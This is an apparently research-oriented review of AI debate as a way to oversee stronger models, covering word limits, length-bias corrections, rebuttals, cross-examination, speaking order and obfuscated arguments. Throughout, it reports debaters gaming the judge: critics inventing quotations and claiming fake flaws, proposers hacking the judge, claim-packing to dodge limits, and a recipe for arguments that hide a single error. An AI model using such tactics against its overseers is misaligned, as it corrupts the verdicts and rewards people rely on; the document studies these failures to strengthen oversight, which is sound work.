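In a debate with a 100-word limit, the task was to find the smallest possible product of two sums that add up to 8. If one sum is E, the product is E(8 − E). The proposer showed that E must be at least about 3.62 and calculated the product at that value. The critic replied, in fewer than 80 words, that E could not equal 3.62.

The judge then checked the point. At 3.62, the three positive numbers in the first sum would all have to be equal. Their product is 1, so each would be 1 and E would be 3, which is a contradiction, so the judge rejected the solution. The critique was short because it left this calculation to the judge, whose evaluation ran to several pages.

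### How strong the evidence is

The finding that unlimited critics take over comes only from preliminary runs, for which Kenton and colleagues give no accuracy figures. They mainly compare debate with limited critiques to training without a critic. This comparison shows that combining a critic with a limit works, but not how much the limit contributes.

The evidence also gives little guidance on where to set the limit. The debate figure pools four runs, one at each of the three limits and one with a different critic prompt. The runs had similar training curves and peak accuracy, so there is no sign that 50 words is better than 150. But one run per limit could not reveal a small difference, and the researchers report no results for limits above 150 words, other than no limit at all.

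The critics allowed 150 words were more aggressive. They used bold text and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, but the proposer's accuracy remained stable. Wells and colleagues' critics learned a similarly harsh tone under a token limit.

Kenton and colleagues tolerate some of this behaviour because they discard the critic after training and keep only the model's ability to write a first solution. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues for the client whether or not the client is guilty. Still, they were disappointed by how often the critic used capital letters and claimed a "catastrophic" flaw instead of pointing to a specific mistake.

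The experiment also does not test a cap on the proposer's solution, which had no length limit. Yet late in debate training, the proposer did not use the impersonation that had spread through the solution-only runs. The presence of an opponent seems to have discouraged it without a length limit.

Slower training could explain part of the result. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter for debate to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. The three solution-only runs differed only in their random seeds, so there is no equally slow run for comparison.

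One test suggests that debate did more than delay the decline. The researchers matched proposers against critics from nearby stages of a run with a 100-word limit. The proposer got better at winning until about 40% of the way through training, and the critic until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and they did not cycle between strategies. The game appears to have stabilized while the proposer was still accurate.

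The researchers estimated a 99.87% probability that debate had the higher peak. They acknowledge that this estimate is overconfident because the calculation treats several solutions to the same problem as independent evidence.

### A weaker judge needs a rebuttal

Kenton and colleagues next weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so it could no longer work through most problems itself. Without a critic, judge hacking was faster than before, and a critique alone protected the judge much less well. The judge's MCC and accuracy both held up best with a critique and rebuttal, next best with a critique alone, and worst with only a solution.

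With a rebuttal, the weakened judge's MCC started lower than the normal judge's had in critique-only debate, but fell at a similar rate. The proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge in critique-only debate. Adding a rebuttal made no difference with the normal judge, whose verdicts had stayed reliable without one.

Against the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed by inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the proposer had misread the problem. A false quotation can fit within even the 50-word limit. The weakened judge was easily swayed, while the normal judge could often check an objection against the solution.

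In one debate, the critic urged the judge to look closely at how the proposer had calculated a derivative, without naming an error. The proposer answered that the calculation was standard and restated what it showed, and the judge correctly accepted the solution. In other rebuttals, the proposer copied the critic's style, using capital letters and accusations. The extra turn improved the verdicts but did not make the debaters behave much better.

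The researchers also tried telling debaters to mislead the judge. A proposer told to give wrong answers began with much lower accuracy, but during training it stopped following the instructions and reached about the same peak accuracy as a normal proposer. With the weakened judge, a critic told to mislead kept inventing errors throughout training. This made the judge's verdicts worse, but the proposer still reached similar accuracy.

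### Other changes that did not help

Kenton and colleagues tried two ways to protect the judge without a critic. In one, the proposer had to write its solution in numbered steps, each with a maximum number of characters, and lost reward for breaking this format. This should have let the judge check one small step at a time, but accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The researchers speculate that following the format took effort away from the mathematics. The rule limited only the length of each step, so the result does not show what a limit on the whole solution would do.

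The other change had the judge compare two solutions and choose the better one, in the hope that seeing a correct solution would help it recognize a wrong one. The proposer hacked this judge faster, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness.

In preliminary debates, allowing draws or using a critic that did not train gave results similar to or worse than the solution-only runs. Limiting the critic is therefore not enough, and the critic also seems to need to improve alongside the proposer.

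### What a word limit costs

Some errors take more words to explain than a length limit allows. Suppose a proof uses a theorem whose conditions are not met, and showing this requires two definitions and a 200-word example. Under a 150-word limit, the critic can name the theorem and state that it does not apply, but must omit the example. A judge who cannot supply the missing steps would have trouble telling this objection from a bluff.

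The limit could also affect what critics learn to look for. If the explanation of a subtle error doesn't fit, a critic will get more reward for a simpler objection, even a trivial one. Kenton and colleagues found critics quibbling over the wording of problems, such as whether the numbers had to be real, but they did not measure how many valid criticisms the limits suppressed.

Another of their experiments suggests that explaining the truth is already hard for these critics. The model learned to classify solutions reasonably well when they trained it on the true answers, but it improved only slowly when they rewarded it for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge was too hard to persuade or that its verdicts were too noisy to learn from.

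A less biased judge might allow a looser limit. Xu and colleagues estimated a bias toward elaborated answers of 0.14 for GPT-5.1 and 0.05 for Claude Opus 4.8, which means these answers would win about 53% and 51% of the time when quality is equal. The Opus figure comes from a single set of answers, though, and training can amplify even a small bias.

### Giving both sides the same budget

Giving equal space to two debaters who defend opposing answers is a natural rule, and in the logistic model it removes the advantage from length. Researchers also use equal budgets to make comparisons fair, as Khan and colleagues did with their 900-word transcripts. Carro and colleagues told both debaters to stay within 100 words per turn, mainly to hold human judges' attention.

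Even when both sides have the same word limit, one can write 150 words while the other writes 80, so the rule also needs a minimum or a check on the actual lengths.

Equal length limits suit a proposer and a critic less well, because the proposer has to present a whole solution while the critic may need to point out only one flaw. Kenton and colleagues deliberately gave the two sides unequal space.

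Limits and penalties on length don't prevent debaters from influencing the judge in other ways. In Liu and colleagues' detective-story experiment, an equal length budget would have made it harder for the verbose side to add a second reason. But the jargon, the fallacies and the repeated return to an early fact could all fit in a speech of normal length. There was no evidence that the four tactics differed in how far they shifted verdicts (p = 0.956).

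#### A tight limit can favour the attacker

Shorter turns help the judge but can hurt the side that has to refute a claim. In the earlier example, debater A made ten 15-word claims in a 150-word turn, and debater B needed 50 words to refute each one. The table shows what happens as the limit falls for both sides, if one of A's claims is false and the judge checks three at random:

| Limit per turn | A's claims | Claims B can refute | Chance the judge finds the false claim alone |
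|---|---|---|---|
| 150 words | 10 | 3 | 30% |
| 75 words | 5 | 1 | 60% |
| 45 words | 3 | 0 | 100% |

With a 45-word limit, the judge can check everything A says but gets no complete refutation from B. That works for a judge who can check claims independently. A judge who depends on B's explanation would do better with a 150-word limit, provided B uses its space on the false claim.

### Correcting the judge's scores for length

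Developers could let debaters write at any length and remove the effect of length from the judge's scores. This would leave room for long explanations, but it is hard to separate the judge's preference for length from the higher quality that longer arguments sometimes have.

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, developed the length-controlled win rate mentioned earlier for a benchmark in which a judge model compares chatbots' answers with those of a baseline model. They fit the judge's preferences with

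$$P(\text{win}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}, \qquad z = q + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{L - L_0}{s}\right) + d$$

Here q is the difference between the two models, L and L₀ are the lengths of their answers, s is the typical spread of the length differences, and d adjusts for the difficulty of the instruction. The number φ measures the effect of length. The tanh function levels off, so very large differences in length add little. Dropping the middle term, as if both answers were equally long, gives the corrected win rate.

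They tested the method by asking GPT-4 Turbo for concise or detailed answers and comparing these with its ordinary ones. Its uncorrected win rate was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. After correction, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the rankings' correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, from 0.94 to 0.98, although this could be chance (p = 0.07).

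#### How a model could exploit the correction

Dubois and colleagues cheated their own length correction by cutting most of GPT-4's answers down to a few characters and leaving only the ones that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The regression attributed the losses to the short length and removed them, so the win rate rose from 3.7% before correction to 25.9% after it. Capping the length effect lowered this to 12.2%. A debater trained on corrected scores might find a similar trick.

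*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method can also give bad estimates unless each model produces both long and short answers. A debater that has learned to always write as much as possible would produce few short ones.

Correcting for length can also move a judge's scores away from people's judgments. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) reports that people preferred GPT-4's concise answers to the benchmark's reference answers 10.8% of the time. The LLM judge preferred them 16.0% of the time, and correcting for length raised that to 35.2%. Part of this gap is intentional, because people saw the answers at their actual lengths and may have valued what the longer ones contained. When the references were instead similar in length to the answers, the judge came within about 1 point of people for concise, detailed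 and high-quality answers. Matching lengths this way is close to giving debaters equal length budgets.

#### Verdicts alone cannot reveal the bias

Xu and colleagues show why correction is so difficult. Suppose a judge prefers a long answer to a short one 70% of the time. The long answer might be better, the judge might be biased, or both might be true. In their model, each answer i has a quality θᵢ and a length xᵢ, and the judge responds to θᵢ + cxᵢ, where c is the bias. For any number δ,

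$$(\theta_i + \delta x_i) + (c - \delta)x_i = \theta_i + c x_i$$

The same verdicts can fit either a strong bias toward long answers or a weaker bias combined with better long answers. More comparisons do not help distinguish the two as long as each answer appears at only one length. In 48 sets of verdicts from real judges, the data contained no information about how to divide the judge's preference between quality and bias, even with 26 times as many comparisons.

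A correction for length therefore relies on an assumption, usually that length and quality are unrelated. Corrections worked well where that assumption held. In one test of misleadingly attractive answers, a correction fitted to human verdicts raised the judge's agreement with people from 58% to 86%. But longer news summaries tended to be better, and a correction that assumed no relationship identified only 43% of the top summaries, down from 52% without it.

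Xu and colleagues propose two remedies:

- **Show the same content at two lengths.** Quality then cancels out of the comparison, and any remaining preference measures the bias. In a debate, this would mean rewriting a critique to be longer or shorter without changing its objections.
- **Test the correction on trusted verdicts.** Developers apply it only if it agrees with a small set of reliable comparisons at least as well as the uncorrected scores do. With ten or more comparisons, this test never approved a harmful correction in 6,000 trials for each sample size. It was cautious, however. Even with 40 comparisons, it approved only 59% of corrections in the cases where length was misleading.

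Developers cannot set a length limit or penalty once and keep it throughout training. If critics learn to pad their arguments, length becomes a worse guide to quality, and developers would have to measure again how well it predicts quality.

#### Correcting an average is easier

Other recent methods correct a judge's average score instead of its individual verdicts. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) does this using the judge's measured error rates. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. If it accepts 60% of all answers, the share that is correct is (60 − 30) / (90 − 30), or 50%.

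*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) uses a small sample of human ratings to estimate an LLM judge's errors and correct for them. In a simulated example, an instruction to write plainly improved a chatbot's answers by 1.5 points out of 25 but also shortened them, so a judge that favoured length scored them no higher. The correction recovered the gain without making the judge less biased.

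These methods could help developers track whether a proposer is really improving, but they don't provide a better reward because they don't identify which verdicts are wrong. Applying the error-rate formula would shift and stretch all the rewards in the same way, so the argument that fooled the judge would still rank first.

### Packing a short turn with claims

Word limits, equal budgets and length corrections all measure length in words, so a debater can get around them by fitting more claims into the same number of words. "The witness lied, the log is incomplete and the times conflict" makes three accusations in 11 words, and the opponent may need 150 to answer them.

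Experiments on political persuasion suggest that models can respond to a length limit by making more claims per word. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted their AI to short messages, the average message length fell by 81%, but the number of checkable claims per conversation fell by only 68%. If the conversations had about the same number of messages, the shorter ones contained roughly 1.7 times as many claims per word.

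Judges may reward elaboration that sounds substantial but adds no content. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini chose the answer with such elaboration in every pair with equal content, but obvious filler counted against an answer. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* measures a preference for informative answers separately from a preference for long ones, and correcting for length may not remove the preference for informative answers. A debater with limited space would do best to cut the filler and keep whatever looks like evidence.

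A limit on the number of claims would address this more directly. Kenton and colleagues prompted the critic to give a single error that changed the final answer and to leave out minor issues, but only the word limit carried a penalty. To penalise extra claims, developers would need a reliable way to count them, and debaters could learn to combine several so that they count as one.

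## Extra rounds, cross-examination and speaking order

Besides limiting the length of each turn, the designers of a debate decide how many turns there are and who takes the last one. An extra turn can let a debater expose a bluff, but it also gives the judge more to read and lets both sides add new claims. In the earlier example, debater A made ten claims per turn and debater B could refute three. After three turns at this rate, B will have refuted nine claims and left 21 unanswered. More turns help B only if A has to defend its old claims instead of adding new ones.

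Early experiments gave little reason to think that more turns help by themselves. Parrish and colleagues tested single-turn and then two-turn debates, and neither helped people answer the questions. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported that debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions on coding and reasoning tasks. Judges who saw only the debaters' answers, without a transcript, did at least as well as judges in either format. When both debaters were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and reading the debate made this worse. Michael and colleagues warned that the best arguments on both sides may be too complex for the judge. More turns of the same kind would probably not help the judge choose between them.

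### Adding one round at a time

Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N sampling to measure what each round contributes. It compared a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and rebuttal. The debaters were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning turned off. The judges were weaker models with downloadable weights, mainly Qwen3.6-35B. The 28 questions included programming problems, ARC-AGI-1 grid puzzles and proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. Sonnet solved each question in more than 5% but at most 60% of its attempts, so there was room to improve.

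The method has four steps:

1. The debater model writes 50 solutions to a question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This takes about 52,500 model calls and costs roughly $500 per question.
2. The judge reads each debate and answers "yes" or "no" to whether the solution is correct. Its score is the probability it gives to "yes" relative to "no".
3. For each solution, the researchers calculate the expected score against a critic that picks the most damaging of m critiques.
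4. They then calculate how often a proposer that picks the highest-scoring of n solutions would submit a correct one.

The last two steps need no further sampling. If the researchers rank N solutions from worst (1) to best (N) and draw n of them at random, allowing repeats, the best one drawn has rank r with probability

$$P(r) = \left(\frac{r}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The first term is the chance that no draw ranks above r, and the second is the chance that every draw ranks below it. With 50 solutions and n = 10, the top solution's chance of being selected is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. The second-ranked solution has a 15% chance, and the top ten together have 89%. With n = 1, every solution has a 2% chance. Proposer accuracy is the total probability of the correct solutions, so one wrong solution that misleads the judge into ranking it first would account for about 18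 percentage points of error at n = 10.

The critic chooses the same way, with the ranking reversed. Suppose a wrong solution has ten possible critiques. Nine miss the error and leave the judge's score at 0.59, while one exposes it and lowers the score to 0. With one critique drawn at random, the expected score is 0.53. A critic that picks the best of ten random draws will use the one that exposes the error 65% of the time, which lowers the expected score to 0.21. A correct solution that scores 0.5 against every critique would rank below the wrong one when the critic draws once and above it when the critic picks the best of ten.

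The scores of 0.59 and 0 come from two real critiques of one program. The task was to find how many steps a random walk takes, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. The proposer had guessed a formula that fitted the example in the problem statement. One critique tried several small cases but miscalculated the one that would have shown the formula was wrong. The other claimed that with two arms of length 1, the formula gives 6 but the correct answer is 4. The formula does fail there, but the correct answer is 5, because the walk takes one step to reach the first end and an average of four more to reach the other. This second critique won despite its error. The judge had to answer in one word and had no space to work through the calculation.

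### What the critique and rebuttal added

Without a critic, choosing programs by the judge's score made them less accurate, as the first section described. Adding a critic reduced this judge hacking on the programming problems and the Lean proofs. On the puzzles, choosing answers by the judge's score raised accuracy by about 20 points even without a critic.

A rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where the proposer also won more often. One likely reason is that a Lean proof can fail because a theorem it uses does not exist or has different conditions. A judge that cannot run Lean has to take a debater's word for this, and the prompt forbade the proposer from conceding. Running the proof through Lean's checker would settle the dispute.

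Choosing more damaging critiques or better rebuttals made almost no difference on average. On five of the ten programming problems, stronger critiques helped because they were better at calculating counterexamples. On one problem they hurt, because even the strongest critique failed to find an input that broke the wrong program. The results were too uncertain to rule out a small overall benefit. Arcadia Alignment suggests that optimising the critic may matter more on harder questions or against a more strongly optimised proposer.

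The critic without optimisation also had an advantage, because each solution's score was averaged over 50 critiques. A follow-up analysis in the comments on the work found that this averaging had a large effect, while deliberately choosing damaging critiques had little effect except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Much of the critic's benefit may therefore have come from reducing noise in the judge's scores. A training run that generates only one critique per solution would give the proposer a noisier reward.

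The main pattern was similar with two other debater models, two other judges and 30 questions chosen more randomly. However, turning off the debaters' reasoning may have handicapped the critic. The critic often listed and retracted several supposed flaws before reaching a real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust it.

### Is it the debate or the extra tokens?

With each added round, the strong model generates more text about a solution. The accuracy gains might come from this extra computation, which the proposer could have used to find a better solution. To test this, Arcadia Alignment generated new solutions with a thinking budget as large as the longest transcript that included a critique and rebuttal.

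The extra thinking made the solutions more accurate on all three kinds of task. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on the Lean proofs, perhaps because writing a proof depends on a long chain of reasoning. Extra thinking did not make the judge any harder to fool, however, and on two of the three kinds of task, selecting among these better solutions by the judge's score still reduced accuracy.

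This control equalises how much the strong model writes but not how much the judge reads, because the extra thinking went into working out a solution, while a critique and rebuttal go into the transcript. The result shows that extra computation alone does not explain debate's advantage on programming problems and puzzles, but it leaves open whether a transcript of the same length without an opponent would have helped the judge as much. Elasky and colleagues came closer to testing this by adding a second consultant to their programming debates, and it did not improve the verdicts.

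Arcadia Alignment also tried giving the extra tokens to the judge. On the programming problems, it let the Qwen judge reason before answering and sampled it eight times per transcript. This improved accuracy when there was no critic but otherwise changed little. A critique from a stronger model helped the judge more than the judge's own additional reasoning did.

### Why experiments disagree about rebuttals

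The experiments differ in how well the judge can check an argument and in whether the debaters have trained:

| Experiment | Task | Judge's response | Optimisation of debaters | Effect of further turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues (2026), normal judge | Mathematics | Long reasoning | Training | No clear difference |
| Kenton and colleagues (2026), weakened judge | Mathematics | Under 50 words | Training | Verdicts held up better |
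| Arcadia Alignment | Code and puzzles | One word | Best-of-N | Proposer more accurate |
| Arcadia Alignment | Lean proofs | One word | Best-of-N | Proposer less accurate |
| Elasky and colleagues | Code and puzzles | Reasoning | None | Verdicts about as accurate |
| Wells and colleagues | Mathematics | Llama 3.1 8B verdict | Training | Verdicts became much less accurate |

A rebuttal seems most useful when the critic attacks correct solutions and the judge cannot tell that the attack is wrong. Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge was in this situation. In Arcadia Alignment's debates, the critic had to attack every solution, including the correct ones. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the proposer, so a correct solution often needed no defence. The judge's ability explains only part of the difference, because Arcadia Alignment's results for code barely changed when the judge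 could reason.

The experiments also measure different things. Suppose a judge scores a correct program 0.60 and a wrong one 0.65, and a rebuttal changes these scores to 0.80 and 0.60. The judge accepts both programs before and after the rebuttal, so its verdicts are no more accurate. But a proposer that picks the higher-scoring program now submits the correct one. Elasky and colleagues measured verdicts, and they caution that rebuttals could still help in training.

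In Wells and colleagues' longer debates, the extra turns let the critic save its attack until the proposer could no longer answer. Best-of-N would probably miss this tactic, because the tactic requires a critic that often holds back in its first turn.

### Cross-examination

A debater can use a rebuttal to answer an objection or to change the subject. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, in which people argued about tricky physics questions before non-expert judges. In free-text debates, dishonest debaters ignored questions or pretended not to understand them. Both sides often reworded their most persuasive points instead of narrowing the disagreement. Even capable, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate did not decide reliably. Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues (2026) also study unstructured debate in *Investigating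 the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy*.

Barnes and colleagues tried making debaters commit to specific claims, but a dishonest debater could then exploit vague wording. Suppose a debater wrongly says that there are five primes up to 10 (there are four: 2, 3, 5 and 7). It supports this with two claims:

- There are three primes between 0 and 5.
- There are two primes between 5 and 10.

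If the opponent attacks the second claim because 7 is the only prime after 5, the debater can say "between" includes 5. If the opponent instead attacks the total because it counts 5 twice, the debater can say the second range starts after 5. The debater chooses between these answers after seeing the objection.

Cross-examination removes that choice. The opponent puts its question to a copy of the debater from the moment it made the claim. The copy doesn't know which objection is coming, so it has to choose a meaning without that information:

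| Copy's answer | What the opponent can attack |
|---|---|
| The second range includes 5 | The total, because it counts 5 twice |
| The second range starts after 5 | The second claim, because only 7 is left |

If the debater later changes the meaning, the opponent can quote the copy's answer, or its refusal to answer, to the judge. Copying an AI model is simple, because the same model can answer from the transcript as it stood at that point. Human debaters had to approximate this, for example by having a teammate leave the room and answer later without having seen the debate in between.

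In the physics debates, the vague terms were harder to spot. One debater argued that when trapped air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement increases and the water spills over. The displacement of the ice alone does increase, but the water would spill only if the combined displacement of the ice and air increased, which it does not. This is hard to explain in a few hundred characters. Cross-examination lets the opponent ask whether "the iceberg" includes the air and then attack whichever step the answer makes false.

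The questioning happens outside the transcript. Questions and answers are limited to 200 characters each, so a quoted exchange adds at most 400 characters to what the judge reads, no matter how many questions the opponent asked to get it. An ordinary extra turn is usually longer and gives the debater time to adapt its answer to the objection.

Barnes and colleagues allow a debater to ask a copy of its opponent the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer it likes. If the copy gives a damaging answer 30% of the time, ten attempts will produce at least one 97% of the time. This could also hurt an honest opponent, because a copy that slips only 5% of the time will still slip at least once in ten attempts 40% of the time. It would be fairer to show the judge how often the copy gave each answer.

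In theory, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE, the class a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, to NEXP, which includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long. This assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. The practical support consists of examples from human debates, where the researchers found cross-examination promising, and does not include a measured rise in accuracy. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano still recommend it for dealing with ambiguity, but it cannot expose an error that neither debater knows how to find.

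### Who speaks last

When debaters take turns, the second speaker has the advantage of one extra reply. In a debate with three turns each, the second speaker can answer all three of the first speaker's arguments, while the first speaker can answer only two of its opponent's, because the third comes after its last turn.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, tested whether speaking order affects the verdict. Four models debated 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. In five of the six pairings of models, the second speaker won significantly more than half of the debates. With 290 debates per pairing, a win rate above about 56% is unlikely to be due to chance.

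The exception was OpenAI's o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most and least successful debaters. The models alternated who spoke first, so if o3 won from either position, first and second speakers would each win about half of the debates. A large difference in skill could therefore hide the effect of order. Speaking order, like length, probably matters most in close debates. The debate questions have no agreed answers, so the experiment does not show how many wrong verdicts the advantage would cause.

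Speaking last isn't always an advantage. Human judges favoured the first speaker in Liu and colleagues' plain detective-story debates. The judges, tasks and formats differed too much to conclude that people favour the first speaker and models favour the second. Developers would need to measure the effect of speaking order with the judge they plan to use.

The usual remedy is to have both sides write at the same time, as in Khan and colleagues' debates. Barnes and colleagues did this so that neither the first nor the last speaker would have an advantage. They also had each side make its own case and attack the other's, because a debater that only attacked could end up arguing within its opponent's misleading account of the problem. Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns in their 2026 experiments because of their earlier result. One argument still has to appear first on the page, so they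 made a second version of every debate with the arguments in each round swapped.

A proposer and critic can't write everything simultaneously, because the critic needs a solution to assess, but they could finish with simultaneous closing statements so that neither has the last word. The critic could still save its main attack for its closing statement, when the proposer couldn't reply. Closing statements would therefore need a rule against new objections, which the judge or some other check would have to enforce.

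### Letting debaters change their minds

More turns could also help if debaters were free to concede. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, asked two models with different answers to look for the truth together. In each turn, both models identified the crux, the point their disagreement depended on. Each then kept its answer or adopted the other's. They stopped when they agreed or after five turns, and a weaker judge then read the discussion and chose an answer.

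The researchers tested this on 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which exactly one of the two models was initially right. The table averages the results for two pairs of models and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B:

| What the judge saw | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Question only | 19.6% |
| Debate | 49.2% |
| Independent arguments from both models | 57.0% |
| Collaborative discussion | 62.1% |

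Debate did no better than picking one of the two models' answers at random, which would be right half the time. The third row controls for length, because each model also wrote five turns of argument there but never saw the other's. Judges did better with these separate arguments than with a debate, so for these judges, letting the models argue with each other made the same number of turns less useful.

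The gains from collaboration depended on the judge's ability. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the experts, collaboration beat debate by an average of 6.3 points for the weakest judges. For two stronger groups of judges, debate beat collaboration by 3.7 and 2.8 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that stronger judges can learn from the conflict itself. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

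Collaboration helps a weak judge mainly by leaving it little to decide. The models agreed on an answer in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini, as judge, accepted that answer at least 99.5% of the time. Most of the remaining errors must therefore have come from both models agreeing on a wrong answer, which Jiang and colleagues call an agreement trap. On average, the judges would have done slightly better by always taking the original answer of the stronger model in each pair, which was right 64.6% of the time. Collaboration did better than that rule for one pair, GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking (67.6% compared with 64.9%), but worse for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 (56.5% compared with 64.4%).

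Discussion among judges can fail in a similar way. In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, panels of identical model judges discussed their verdicts after reading a debate. Judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one, even though those with the correct answer had been more confident. The pattern reversed in panels that mixed different models. For human judges, a weighted vote worked better than other group methods and raised accuracy from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

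Jiang and colleagues assume that both models follow their instructions in good faith, and they did not train the models with this protocol. Training would make that assumption less reliable. If the models were rewarded whenever the judge accepted their shared answer, and the judge accepted almost every shared answer, they could earn the reward by agreeing on any answer.

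## Long arguments whose error nobody can find

In most of the debates so far, somebody could have pointed to the error. A critic knew which input broke the program, or the story contained a sentence that settled the question. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano described a harder case, the obfuscated argument, in which a debater with the wrong answer can build an argument with a fatal error that neither the judge nor the opponent can feasibly locate. The opponent may be certain that the conclusion is false and still not know which step to attack.

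### Repairing debate with human debaters

Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues came across the problem in debates where people stood in for AI models and argued over physics questions from the book *Thinking Physics*. The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes. They set the target this high because a small gain over a baseline would not show the clear, systematic advantage for honesty they were looking for.

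Free-form debates did not reach the target, so the researchers tried recursive debate. In each round, both debaters support their position with two to four claims in at most 250 characters, and have another 250 characters for objections. The next round is about one of the disputed claims. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate, so the judge only has to settle one narrow point.

Dishonest debaters found ways around these rules, and the researchers kept changing them:

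| Problem | Repair |
|---|---|
| True claims that together mislead | The next round can be about whether the claims support the answer |
| Vague wording | Cross-examination |
| Returning to the same question again and again | A debater pays a few points to choose the next claim |
| Exaggerated certainty | Points depend on the probabilities that the debaters state |
| Careless judges | A screening test |

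To pass the screening test, people had to answer all five critical-reasoning questions correctly but get at least one easy physics question wrong. The judges were therefore careful readers who would still find the debate questions hard.

Barnes explained the reason for charging points to steer the debate in a 2021 podcast interview with Daniel Filan. An honest debater who knows where the opponent's error is can give up points to steer the debate towards it, then earn them back by winning. A dishonest debater who attacks a sound argument keeps giving up points without ever reaching an error. This method fails on obfuscated arguments because the honest debater doesn't know where the error is.

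### Hiding a factor

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two secret primes. The honest debater can show that the number is not prime, because a standard test detects this without finding the factors. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime. In a slightly simplified version of their example, the debate goes like this:

1. The dishonest debater picks a number X and makes two claims. There is no prime factor below X, and there is none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. If both were true, the number would be prime.
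2. The honest debater knows that one claim is false, but to know which one, it would need to know roughly where the smaller factor lies. Neither debater can work that out, so it challenges one claim at random.
3. The dishonest debater splits that range in two and makes the same pair of claims about the halves.
4. The honest debater guesses again. Once it has guessed wrong, every later claim is true, and the dishonest debater can safely defend all of them.

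After seven splits, the honest debater has a 1 in 128 chance of having chosen correctly every time. Reaching a range small enough to search would take hundreds more splits.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular argument would defeat debate. The honest side has a fairly short proof that its test works, and a judge might see that a mistake in that proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048.

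The physics arguments were harder to tell apart. In one debate, Barnes played both sides of a question about how far water squirts from two pipes. Barnes knew that without friction both jets had to travel the same distance, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. The dishonest side used Bernoulli's principle, which links faster flow to lower pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and would squirt farther. Barnes was fairly sure the argument was wrong but could not find the flaw.

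#### How to build one for any claim

A debater can construct such an argument for any false claim F. It picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true and that neither side can check, then claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these two claims is false, but nobody can tell which. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false and the second is true, because in logic an "if" statement is false only when its condition is true and its conclusion is false.

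The debater supports each of these claims in the same way, using a new uncertain statement each time. The number of claims doubles to four, then eight, and reaches 128 after seven rounds, but there is still only one error.

Barnes and Christiano suggest building an argument in ordinary language by repeatedly choosing a supporting claim that sounds like something an honest debater would say, and that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has made enough false assumptions that the wrong answer is easy to support.

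### One wrong step in a hundred

Suppose an argument has 100 steps and its conclusion depends on all of them. One step is wrong, but both debaters and the judge think each step is 99% likely to be right. An opponent who may challenge only one step has to guess, and finds the error 1% of the time. Otherwise, the judge examines a correct step and rules for the dishonest debater. If the verdict determines the training reward, the dishonest debater is rewarded for a false conclusion 99% of the time.

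Now take a sound argument of the same form. The honest debater defends it, and the dishonest one objects that there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge hears the same things in both cases:

| | Argument with one error | Sound argument |
|---|---|---|
| The defender's position | Each step is very likely to be right | Each step is very likely to be right |
| The opponent's position | One step is wrong, but I can't tell which | One step is wrong, but I can't tell which |
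| Chance that a random step passes a check | 99% | 100% |

A judge who accepts every long argument in which nobody can find an error will accept false conclusions along with true ones. Rejecting all of these arguments means rejecting true conclusions too, and training would then discourage correct answers that need a long justification. If half of the arguments are sound, either policy is right half of the time.

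Checking a few steps barely helps. If the judge starts out undecided and finds no error in k different steps, the probability that the argument is sound is

$$P(\text{sound}) = \frac{1}{1 + \frac{100-k}{100}} = \frac{100}{200-k}$$

The judge's accuracy is 50.3% after one check and 67% after 50. Reaching the researchers' target of 90% takes 89 checks, by which point the judge has read almost the whole argument.

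#### Scoring the debaters' confidence

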